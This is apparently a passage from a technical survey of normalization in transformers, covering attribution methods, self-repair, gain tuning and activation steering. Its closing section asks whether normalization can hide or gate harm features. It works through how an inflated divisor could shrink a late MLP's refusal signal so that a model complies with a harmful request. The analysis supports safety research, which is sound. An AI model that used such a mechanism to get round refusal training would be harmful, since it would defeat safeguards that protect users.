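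Heimersheim nevertheless argues that because a model can adapt so easily, researchers probably miss little by holding the divisor constant when they analyze an ordinary model. But a model can also adapt by replacing a mechanism that mattered or by learning to do without it. Average loss could then rise only slightly, just as it would if the mechanism had never mattered. A small rise in average loss can also hide large changes in calibration or on rare inputs.

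## What circuit analysis misses when it treats the divisor as fixed

To find a circuit, the group of components behind a particular behavior, researchers measure how much each component affects the output. Several common methods hold the normalization divisors at the values they had in a recorded run, so they miss anything a component does by changing a divisor. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the resulting error averages about half the size of the heads' effects.

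In a standard example, GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, copy the name to the output. Several experiments below use this task, which is called indirect object identification.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, note that "circuit" originally meant a network of features and the weights between them. Many papers now use the word for any set of components with measured effects.

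### Which methods freeze the divisor

| Method | What it measures | What it does with the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | The change in the logits after subtracting a component's output from the final stream | Recomputes the final divisor |
| Direct logit attribution | The component's output, projected onto the logits | Freezes the final divisor |
| Activation patching | The change in the output after replacing one activation and rerunning the rest of the model | Recomputes every later divisor |
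| Attribution patching | A gradient-based estimate of activation patching | Uses the divisor's slope at its recorded value |
| Attribution graphs | The contributions of features to one another and to the logits | Freezes every divisor |

Activation patching includes all of a component's effects through normalization, because the model recomputes every later divisor using the new activation. But it gives a single number for the whole effect, so it doesn't show how much came through a divisor. It is also slow, since every component needs its own run.

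According to Baroni and colleagues, interpretability researchers most often treat the divisor as constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* reports that the divisor varies little between inputs, apart from the first token and end-of-text markers, which partly justifies this approach. However, even a small change in the divisor can be large compared with the effect of a single component.

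### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

Let r be the final residual stream vector, c the part that one component wrote, and σ the final divisor. Let u be the unembedding vector for the correct next token, with the gains and mean subtraction folded in. The two measurements are then

direct effect = u · r / σ(r) − u · (r − c) / σ(r − c)

direct logit attribution = u · c / σ(r)

The direct effect compares the logit with and without the component and uses the correct divisor for each case. Direct logit attribution uses the recorded divisor for both cases, so everything except c cancels out. The direct effect minus the attribution is

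u · (r − c) · (1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c))

This error depends on the other components' total contribution to the logit, u · (r − c). Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and direct logit attribution gives one head a score of 0.5. If the head's vector is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest of it, removing the head shortens the stream by about 2 percent. The smaller divisor raises the other components' contribution from 9.5 to about 9.7, so the logit falls by about 0.3 rather than 0.5.

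A component that acts only through the divisor has u · c = 0, so direct logit attribution gives it a score of zero. In the earlier example, a confidence neuron doubled the final divisor and changed three logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0). Its direct effect is therefore (−1, −0.5, 0), but its attribution scores are (0, 0, 0).

The error is often smaller for a difference between two logits. Suppose the correct token leads a competitor by 2, and the head accounts for 0.5 of that lead. Removing the head raises the remaining 1.5 to about 1.53, so the direct effect is about 0.47, close to the attribution score of 0.5. Studies of the name-mover circuit usually measure such a difference, so they are less sensitive to the final divisor than studies of a single logit.

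### The error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues calculated both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
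| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero follows from the formulas, because the two quantities are identical when σ is constant. The intervals for the other two versions overlap widely, so fine-tuning itself may not have changed the error.

The 49 percent error is an average, and individual heads' scores can be off by more or less than that. A head's error depends on what the other components contribute, so it can be large even for a head that contributes almost nothing. The relative error may be much smaller for the few heads that matter most on a given token. To find a circuit, researchers mainly need to know which heads are important, and this experiment didn't test whether direct logit attribution ranks them correctly.

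How a head is removed also matters, because subtracting its whole output usually changes the stream's length more than replacing that output with a typical one. If the logits were not centered around zero, part of the error would come from an offset that all tokens share, which softmax cancels. The figure covers only the final normalization layer, and GPT-2 Small has 24 others.

### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

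Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching for all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on another, the estimated change in the output L is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient accounts for the divisor, but only for small changes around a. A large change can make the estimate badly wrong. The table shows this for a two-channel vector that a normalization layer scales to length 1.

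| Change in the input | Actual change in the first output | Gradient estimate | Estimate with a frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) to (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The original vector points along the first channel, and the normalization layer's Jacobian cancels changes in that direction, so the gradient misses the drop in the first row. Freezing the divisor gives the right answer in that row because the two vectors have the same length, but the wrong answer in the second row, where only the length changes.

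Researchers expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in attribution patching, especially when they patch the whole residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 name-mover prompts, comparing a version of GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm to a fine-tuned control that kept it. For each layer, they summed the errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the control.

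Removing LayerNorm did not help. The average result over layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where a positive value would mean improvement. Most of the error probably comes from other nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention softmax and the neurons' activation functions.

The test covers one task in one small model. Fine-tuning without LayerNorm could also have made the other parts more nonlinear, which would hide an improvement. But if LayerNorm had been the main cause, removing it should have made a visible difference.

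### Freezing the divisor only in the gradient

Freezing the divisor can also be part of a better estimate. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ordinary gradient in attribution patching with one based on relevance propagation, which works backward from the model's output, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer.

If we multiply each input channel of a normalization layer by its gradient and add up the results, the total is zero, because lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the output. The channels as a group therefore get no credit for an output they fully determine. RelP uses the real divisor in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, so the credit adds up to the output again.

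RelP also treats attention weights as constants, simplifies the gradient of activation functions, and halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two values. Jafari and colleagues compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of name-mover prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with activation patching was 0.956, while ordinary attribution patching's was 0.006. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

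These results don't show how much freezing the divisor helped, because the comparison changed all the rules at once. The null result from Baroni and colleagues suggests that the other rules matter more. The task also suits a frozen divisor. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so their vectors probably have similar lengths, as in the first row of the table above.

Integrated gradients, a slower alternative, averages the gradient over several points between a and a′ and recomputes the divisor at each one. On a subject–verb agreement task in Pythia 70M, circuits found with RelP reproduced the model's behavior about as well as those found with integrated gradients using ten points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses RelP to score components.

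RelP still misses some effects of the divisor. A confidence neuron that writes only to the unembedding's null space would again get a score of zero. A high correlation on the name-mover task is weak evidence of how well RelP handles such neurons, because that task measures a difference between two logits, which a confidence neuron only scales.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to an output on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the MLP blocks using more interpretable features. They then add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention weights and normalization divisors at the values recorded on that prompt.

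On the original prompt, this replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real one, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. But the graph doesn't show why a divisor had its recorded value. If a divisor were twice as large on one prompt as on another, every contribution passing through it would be half as strong, for reasons missing from the graph. A feature that acts only by increasing the residual stream's norm would appear to do nothing.

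Ameisen and colleagues list the fixed attention weights among the method's main limitations. They discuss the fixed divisors when they test how the two models respond to changes in their activations. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the effects gradually diverged in direction and became very different in size.

The researchers suspect that the fixed divisors caused the errors in size. This is plausible, because normalization would limit the effect of an oversized change in the real model but not in the replacement model. The attention weights can't be responsible, since they were fixed in both models for this test. But the errors were worse with larger transcoders, even though the divisors were fixed in every case, so the transcoders must contribute too.

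The graphs are more reliable for identifying which features matter. On 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model.

Growing divisors can also make the graphs longer. As the stream grows with depth, the model has to strengthen a feature repeatedly to keep it readable. On a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, a graph from transcoders trained separately for each layer contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to all later layers, and this reduced the path to features in the first layer. Both graphs reflect the model's response to the growing stream, but neither includes the divisors that make that response necessary.

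### Self-repair through the divisor

When researchers remove a component, the output often changes less than the component's direct contribution would suggest, because other parts of the model compensate. This is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might otherwise explain why a model learns backups.

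Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They showed that the final divisor can produce self-repair even if no other component changes:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

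S and S′ are the final divisors before and after the removal. In the earlier example, the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is about 1.02. The logit therefore changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or about −0.3, which gives a self-repair of 0.2.

The last layer of the Pythia models provides a clean test. Attention and MLP blocks in these models run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. Any self-repair must then come from the divisor. Rushing and Nanda removed one such head in Pythia 160M and looked at the 2 percent of tokens to which it contributed most. They compared three ways of removing it:

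- Replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowered the divisor on 90.66 percent of these tokens.
- Replacing its output with the average lowered the divisor on 98.75 percent.
- Setting its output to zero lowered the divisor on all of them.

For another last-layer head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

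Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate the divisor's effect at around 30 percent. They calculated this as a share of the head's direct contribution, although in places they describe it as a share of self-repair. For example, if a head contributes 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3, and the divisor restores 0.15, then the divisor restores 30 percent of the contribution but accounts for half of the self-repair.

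The estimate is also rough. It covers only the 2 percent of tokens to which each head contributed most, and Rushing and Nanda clipped each value to between 0 and 100 percent because some were extreme. They recommend treating the estimate as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement.

Other self-repair happens when later components change their output. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If the head is removed, they cancel less, so the logit falls by less than expected. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10 percent of that head's contribution in over 40 percent of the cases examined.

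When removing a head reduces a token's lead over a competitor, the final divisor can restore lost lead only in proportion to the lead that remains. It can't replace the information the head supplied.

### Backup heads with the divisors held fixed

The name-mover circuit in GPT-2 Small is a well-known example of self-repair. The model normally gives the correct name a logit 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing the three name-mover heads reduces this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

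Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a method to find such backups. They measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the name movers. Removing a backup should have a much larger effect the second time. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the normal model.

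A smaller divisor amplifies whatever is left in the stream, so it could also make the remaining heads look more important. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all divisors fixed at their original values. The backups kept about 80 percent of their increase, the other heads' average change fell below zero, and the ranking score rose to 0.983.

This is strong evidence that the backups take over the task themselves, at least in this circuit. The changed divisors mostly added noise by making unrelated heads look more important, so freezing the divisor made this circuit easier to find.

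### Measuring the divisor's effect separately

Researchers can measure the divisor's effect for any component with the test that Stolfo and colleagues applied to confidence neurons, which compares an intervention's results when the divisors are recomputed with its results when they are kept at their recorded values.

The split depends slightly on which change we make first. In the example with a logit of 10, removing the head first lowers the logit by 0.5, and the new divisor then raises it by about 0.2. If we change the divisor first, the logit rises by 0.2, and removing the head then lowers it by 0.51. The difference is small here but grows with the change in the divisor.

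A researcher can also treat the divisor as its own part of the circuit by replacing it with the value from another prompt while leaving the vector unchanged. This shows whether the divisor matters, but not which components set it. For that, we can use the fact that the squared length of r is the sum of c · r over all components. Each component's share is therefore

c · r / ‖r‖²

The shares add up to 1, although a component that points against the stream has a negative share. The head in the earlier example is a fifth as long as the stream and at right angles to the rest of it, so its share is 4 percent.

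In direct logit attribution, recomputing the final divisor after removing a part of the residual stream takes little work, because it doesn't require running the model again. But the parts' effects then no longer sum to the total. Suppose a stream has two perpendicular parts of lengths 3 and 4, and only the part of length 3 contains the feature we want to measure. The stream's length is 5, so after scaling it to length 1 the feature measures 0.6. Removing the part of length 3 lowers the measurement to 0, while removing only the part of length 4 raises it to 1. The two effects are therefore 0.6 and −0.4, which sum to 0.2 instead of 0.6.

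| Part | Effect with the divisor recomputed | Score with the divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Length 3, contains the feature | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Length 4, does not contain it | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The frozen scores add up to the actual value but don't show that the longer part weakens the feature. Recomputing the divisors shows the weakening, but the resulting effects don't add up to that value. Attribution graphs need contributions that add up, so they can't use recomputed divisors without giving up their simple structure.

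Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm while removing components, because this keeps the model closer to its normal state. Freezing works well if the changed divisor is a side effect of the experiment, as it mostly was for the backup heads. But it would hide how a confidence neuron works, so comparing results with and without freezing is safer than always choosing one.

### Models that are easier to analyze

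Another approach is to study models without normalization, such as the GPT-2 models from Baroni and colleagues. In these models, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect. Attribution patching still has its other errors, and methods that freeze attention weights can't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

Baroni and colleagues caution that results from models whose normalization was removed after training may not apply to the originals, because the two versions differ internally. The alternative is to train a model without normalization from the start, but the language models of this kind that they cite are very small.

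DynamicTanh would solve only part of the problem. It prevents one channel from rescaling the others, but components that write to the same channel still affect each other. Suppose two components each write 4 to a channel, and DynamicTanh has an input scale of 0.5. Together they produce an output of almost 1, but removing either one lowers it by less than 0.04, so each looks unimportant when removed alone.

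Designing a model for interpretability doesn't necessarily reduce its dependence on normalization. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues designed a model to make its neurons easier to interpret, but it contains additional LayerNorm layers. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* describes these extra layers as a separate obstacle to interpretability.

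## Changing behavior by editing gains or vector lengths

Researchers can change a finished model's behavior by retraining only the gains in its normalization layers, or by steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Retraining the gains has helped text models describe images, but a gain multiplies its channel by the same number for every input. Steering can target one feature, but the division in the next normalization layer limits how strong that feature can get and weakens everything else.

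### What a gain can and cannot change

Halving every gain in a final RMSNorm halves all the logits, which has the same effect as doubling the softmax temperature. This makes predictions less confident at every token in every text, whereas a confidence neuron can lower confidence at one token and not at the next.

Editing a gain also can't isolate a feature that is spread over several channels. Suppose two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a neuron with weights (1, 1) measures the first. Its weighted sum is 2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Doubling the first channel's gain has the same effect as changing the neuron's weights to (2, 1), which makes the sums 3 and 1. The neuron now responds more strongly to the first feature, but it also responds to the second.

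An edited gain is the same for every text, but its effects can still vary between texts because the neurons after it are nonlinear. For example, a larger gain might push a neuron's input above zero in only some texts.

### Why models train better with gains

In a pre-norm model, gains can be folded into the next matrix, so they add nothing to what the model can compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that they still matter in training. Gains make up 80,640 of the 1.03 billion parameters in their Llama-style model, or 0.008 percent. Training a 120-million-parameter model without gains raised its final loss by 0.028, or by 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate.

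Gains help because each effective weight is the product of a gain and a matrix weight, and training adjusts both. As the matrix weights for a channel grow, its gain grows too, and a larger gain makes the product change faster. Wang and colleagues proved for a simplified linear model that this lowers the loss at every moment of training.

Gains can also grow too large. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports an extreme case in small transformers trained on logic problems. Models with RMSNorm solved 98 to 100 percent of problems like those in training when weight decay applied to all parameters, but stayed near chance, at 49 to 55 percent, when the normalization parameters were exempt.

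In the sandwich arrangement, the gains on a block's output directly set how much the block adds to each channel of the stream, so editing them changes the size of the block's contribution relative to what is already there. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-style models got worse with weight decay on these gains but better with weight decay on the input gains.

### Rebuilding a network by scaling its neurons

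Experiments had shown that image networks with random, frozen weights could reach accuracy far above chance when researchers trained only the normalization parameters. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, then proved that training only these scales and shifts can in theory make a random network reproduce any given fully connected ReLU network, if the random network has enough neurons.

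If the target layer has d inputs and d outputs, its matrix has d² entries. The construction replaces this matrix with two random ones. The first maps the d inputs to d² neurons, and the second maps those neurons to d outputs. Each neuron has its own adjustable scale, and large enough biases can keep ReLU from changing any of the neurons' values. Every entry of the combined matrix is then a weighted sum of the scales, so matching the target means solving d² linear equations with d² unknowns. Giannou and colleagues proved that a solution exists with probability 1.

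If d is 1,000, reproducing a layer with one million weights this way takes a million adjustable scales and two billion frozen weights. The proof calculates the scales directly and doesn't show that training would find them. It also treats the normalization statistics as constants, so the result doesn't depend on the division.

A pre-norm transformer has far fewer gains than this construction needs. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 in each normalization layer, but rebuilding a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would take 16.8 million. The theorem therefore can't explain why gain training works in pretrained language models, which presumably already have most of the abilities they need.

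### Teaching text models to describe images

In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) trained gains to help text models work with images. They connected an image encoder to each language model through a linear layer and first trained that layer on image captions. They then fine-tuned the combined model on 80,000 image–text pairs. The paper uses the term LayerNorm throughout, but Llama 2 and Vicuna, a model based on Llama, use RMSNorm, so the normalization parameters trained in these models are gains.

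The table gives scores on MSCOCO, an image-captioning test where higher is better. LoRA is a common method that trains small matrices added to the frozen ones. The method in the fourth column also trains the connector, the word embeddings and the output matrix.

| Model | All weights | LoRA | Gains and other parts | Gains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 67.5 | 63.9 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.1 | 62.0 | 88.9 | 65.1 |
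| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 66.3 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.9 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 64.2 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 52.7 |
| Share trained, 7B | 95.7% | 5.92% | 3.78% | 0.004% |
| Share trained, 13B | 97.7% | 4.30% | 2.50% | 0.003% |

Training the gains with the other parts gave the best captions in all five models. Training only the gains worked much better than full fine-tuning in Vicuna, equally well in Llama 2 7B and worse in the other three. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in an image, Llama 2 7B scored only 51 to 53 percent when only the gains were trained, close to chance. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 13B did no better on that test, so some of the baselines were weak.

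Researchers have since used the method for other tasks. *Concept Drift Guided LayerNorm Tuning for Efficient Multimodal Metaphor Identification* (2025) uses it to identify metaphors in combined images and text. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) notes that earlier studies did not examine closely enough why it works.

### Gains and memorized labels

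Removing gains can affect how a model handles errors in its training data. In *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, Singhal and Kim (2025) fine-tuned 13 pretrained models on six classification datasets that contained a few deliberately wrong labels. In one version of each model, they removed the gains and biases but kept the division.

The result depended on the position of the normalization layers. Most post-norm models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, kept roughly the same test accuracy but memorized fewer wrong labels, and often predicted the true label instead. DistilBERT was an exception and still memorized the wrong labels. Pre-norm models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2, lost much of their test accuracy and still memorized wrong labels. In both groups, removing the parameters from early layers had the largest effect.

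Pre-norm accuracy probably dropped because changing the gains damaged the pretrained model. A pre-norm model can compute the same function without gains, but this model's matrices had adapted to the gains it was trained with. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model from an earlier section, for example, resetting an outlier channel's gain from 0.004 to 1 would make that channel 250 times stronger in the next block's input. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate may not correct such a large change.

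The number of wrong labels may also have been very small. The paper's main text puts it at 1 percent of the training set, but the appendix describes changing 1 percent of a single class. In the TweetTopic dataset, which has 2,858 training examples in six classes, 1 percent of one class would be about five labels if the classes were equally large.

*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared vision transformers with and without LayerNorm. The models with LayerNorm fitted mislabeled data better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gains, because the other models lacked the whole layer, including the division.

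### How normalization turns steering into rotation

To steer a model, researchers usually record its activations on texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. They average each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction s. While the model runs, they add α · s to the residual stream at one layer, where α is the steering strength.

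LayerNorm's bias also adds a fixed vector to each block's input, but after the division, so the other features keep their strength. A steering vector s normally enters the stream before the division, so the next block receives a vector of standard length that points closer to s. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) therefore describes the addition as a rotation of less than 180 degrees. Removing the stream's component along s, another common edit, rotates the vector to 90 degrees from s.

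Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derive the strength needed to reach a given angle. If the stream x starts at an angle θ₀ to s, turning it to an angle θ takes

α = ‖x‖ · sin(θ₀ − θ) / sin θ

This is their formula rewritten in terms of angles. If the stream starts at right angles to s, the added vector must be as long as the stream to bring it within 45 degrees of s, 5.7 times as long for 10 degrees, and 57 times as long for 1 degree.

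The table shows the same stream as the steering strength increases. The third column gives the steered feature as a share of its largest possible value after normalization, and the last column gives the remaining strength of the features already in the stream.

| Added length, relative to the stream | Angle to s | Steered feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 84° | 10% | 99.5% |
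| 0.5 | 63° | 45% | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 27° | 89% | 45% |
| 5 | 11° | 98% | 20% |
| 10 | 6° | 99.5% | 10% |

Adding a short vector strengthens the steered feature and barely weakens the others. Once the vector is more than about twice as long as the stream, lengthening it strengthens the feature only a little more but keeps shrinking the others. Going from 5 to 10 times the stream's length adds less than two percentage points to the steered feature and halves everything else.

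With a very large α, every steered token's vector points almost exactly along s, whatever the text contains, much like a spike token's. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes this limit for transformers and finds, as expected, that the model's prediction error is lowest near zero strength, rises as the strength grows in either direction, and then levels off.

### Measuring strength relative to the stream

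The same α can have very different effects in different models. In Llama 3 8B, where the average stream length across layers is 12, adding a perpendicular vector of length 12 turns an average token by 45 degrees. In GPT-2 XL, where the average is 237, the same addition turns it by only about 3 degrees.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the length of each token's vector. The added vector then turns long and short token vectors by the same angle if they start at the same angle to it.

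The two choices differ most for spike tokens. The longest vectors in Llama 3 8B have a length of about 550, so adding a vector of length 12 turns them by little more than 1 degree. An addition scaled to each token's length would turn spike tokens as much as other tokens, which could disturb the nearly constant vector that attention heads use as a sink.

### Concept information is in the direction

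Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether a vector's length carries any of the information that steering targets. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the stream at its original length, on the stream scaled to length 1, and on the length alone.

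| Model and dataset | Original vector | Scaled to length 1 | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, truthfulness | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, toxicity | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment (SST-2) | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |

Scaling the vectors to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. Probes using length alone scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to chance. This held even in Gemma, where the vector length at the last prompt token varied by about 53 percent around its average, compared with 6 to 9 percent in the other models.

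The result fits the architecture, since normalization removes the length from each block's input. But the result covers only a few broad concepts, and length can still affect the output in other ways, as it does with confidence neurons.

### How length affects output quality

Length did affect how well the steered models predicted ordinary text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each token's vector at a layer three quarters of the way through the model until it had a chosen cosine with s. They then multiplied the vector's length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2, keeping its direction fixed. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average change in the steering tasks' scores at the original length.

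| Cosine with s | Length × 0.9 | Original length | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 points |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the vector 20 percent longer cut perplexity by almost half but left it more than 80 times its normal level, so the text model was badly damaged either way. At a cosine of 0.3, which already gave most of the benefit on the steering tasks, changing the length made little difference.

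Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. Normalization makes this unlikely, because the next block receives the same input at every length. But lengthening the stream does reduce later blocks' influence on it, to about 83 percent at 1.2 times the length. Strong steering probably distorts what later blocks write, so reducing their influence would limit the damage.

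They also compared rotating each token's vector at constant length with adding to the vector until it reaches the same angle. Addition makes the vector longer, by a factor of about 1.4 when it starts perpendicular to the target direction and ends at a cosine of 0.7 with it. At high strengths, addition often gave much lower perplexity than rotation and better scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

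But scaling the token vectors back to their original lengths made little difference when the same steering vector was added to every token. The first token might explain this, because its vector is very long. Adding a fixed vector barely rotates it, while methods that set an angle for each token rotate it a lot and could disrupt attention sinks. Leaving the first token unsteered would test this explanation.

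### Steering without changing the length

Vu and Nguyen's Angular Steering rotates vectors within a fixed plane and leaves everything outside that plane unchanged. The plane contains the steering direction and a second direction that is the same for all tokens. Fixing the plane makes the angle easy to set and allows rotations of more than 180 degrees.

Keeping the plane fixed also limits how far a token's vector can turn toward s. If the vector has length 10 but its component in the plane has length 2, rotating that component can't raise the vector's cosine with s above 0.2. Ordinary addition has no such limit, because it turns the vector in the plane that contains the vector and s.

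Xenos and colleagues compared the two methods on prompts where the model should express a particular emotion. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 100. The scores below are each method's best while its text remained fluent and relevant.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.5 | 19.7 | 23.2 |
| Angular Steering | 18.1 | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| Adding the difference of averages | 58.6 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
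| An instruction in the prompt | 74.3 | 66.3 | 76.7 |

Vu and Nguyen reported robust control with Angular Steering, but in this comparison it barely changed the models' behavior. Its fixed plane is a likely reason, although the methods also differ in where they change the model.

When a vector's length and its angle to s are fixed, the rest of the vector can still point in many directions. Aparin and Gaintseva turned it by a further 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by about 22 percent on average. Turning it toward directions in which activations normally vary a lot did more damage than turning it toward random ones.

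Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use this freedom to reduce side effects. From all vectors y with the required length and angle, their method looks for the one that minimizes

(y − x)ᵀ Σ (y − x)

The matrix Σ is the average of h hᵀ over activations h from reference text, so the measure of side effects gives more weight to changes along heavily used directions. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks.

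The choice of s can matter more than the method of moving toward it. If the texts used to find s differ in topic as well as in the intended property, steering also pushes the model toward that topic. To test this, Xenos and colleagues deliberately took about 90 percent of the examples from one group of topics, and the score of a direction based on simple averages fell by 46 percent. The score of their own method, which filters out variation that the target shares with other concepts, fell by only 12 percent. In the emotion test, adding a filtered direction raised the scores to 80.1 in Qwen3 8B and 89.4 in Gemma 2 9B.

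## Whether normalization can hide or gate safety-relevant representations

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Normalization could contribute to such failures, because dividing a token's vector by a large number weakens every feature in it, including one for harm. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Existing safety studies measured other parts of the model, and most of their results can be explained without normalization.

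### Attenuation, gating and concealment

The idea that normalization hides a safety feature can mean three things:

- Attenuation: the feature is present in the residual stream but too weak after normalization to affect the output.
- Gating: the divisor changes with the input, and this change decides whether the feature takes effect.
- Concealment: a component affects the output by changing a divisor, so attribution methods that freeze the divisor give it a score near zero.

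A small gain can attenuate a feature but can't gate it, because the gain is the same for every text.

| Claim | Possible in principle | Ordinary behavior | Safety behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Yes | Clear for spike tokens and for an outlier channel in a video model | Harm signals often persist without refusal, but nobody has measured the divisor's part |
| Gating | Yes | Good evidence from confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small | None from normal safety training; one unlearning method comes close |
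| Concealment | Yes | Good evidence from the same neurons | None |

A confidence neuron could affect how often a model refuses even when direct logit attribution gives the neuron a score of zero. Suppose an answer can begin with either a refusal token or a compliance token, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. If the model samples from its probabilities, it refuses 88 percent of the time. Such a neuron could double the final divisor, which would cut the logit difference to 1 and the refusal rate to 73 percent. It would make no difference in a model that always takes the most probable token.

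### Whether a shared divisor can reverse a decision

The main objection is that the normalization divisor scales every feature of a token by the same factor, so it can't make compliance stronger than refusal if refusal was stronger before. Yin, Han and Li (2026) use this argument to justify leaving normalization out of their study of refusal and attention heads, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They expect the scaling to have little effect on which heads contribute most.

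The objection holds for the final RMSNorm, which can shrink the refusal token's lead but can't reverse it. An earlier norm can reverse it, because it rescales only what a block reads, and the block then adds its output to the unscaled stream. Suppose the stream already favors compliance by 2 units and a late MLP normally writes 3 units toward refusal, so the model refuses by a margin of 1. If an earlier block adds a long, unrelated vector that doubles the divisor before this MLP, it halves every reading in the MLP. Each neuron in a Llama model multiplies two readings, so a strongly active neuron's output falls to a quarter or less. The MLP now writes at most 0.75 units toward refusal, and the model complies by a margin of at least 1.25.

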